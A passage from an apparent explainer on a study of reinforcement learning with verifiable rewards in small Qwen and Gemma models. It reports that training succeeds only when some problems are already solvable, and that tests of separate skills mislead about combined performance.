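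The two Qwen models were good at each operation separately, but without examples that combined the two, they never solved a test problem, even after RLVR. With a hundred such examples, they produced some complete solutions, and RLVR then made many more problems solvable within 64 samples.

Gemma also scored zero on the 150 test problems before RLVR, but it still learned because it could already solve a few of the training problems. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough to earn some rewards. To predict whether RLVR will work, developers should therefore sample on the training problems too.

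Tests of separate skills can also mislead. Copies that had learned only the first operation, and had been trained on the second only within 300 combined examples, scored about zero when tested on the second alone. Yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions, and after RLVR their single-attempt scores on the combined problems reached 17% to 40%. Qu therefore does not claim that component scores predict the outcome of training better than sampling whole solutions does. The experiments used models of under 2 billion parameters and a task with only two known operations, whereas a real mathematics problem can have several valid solutions that break into different steps.
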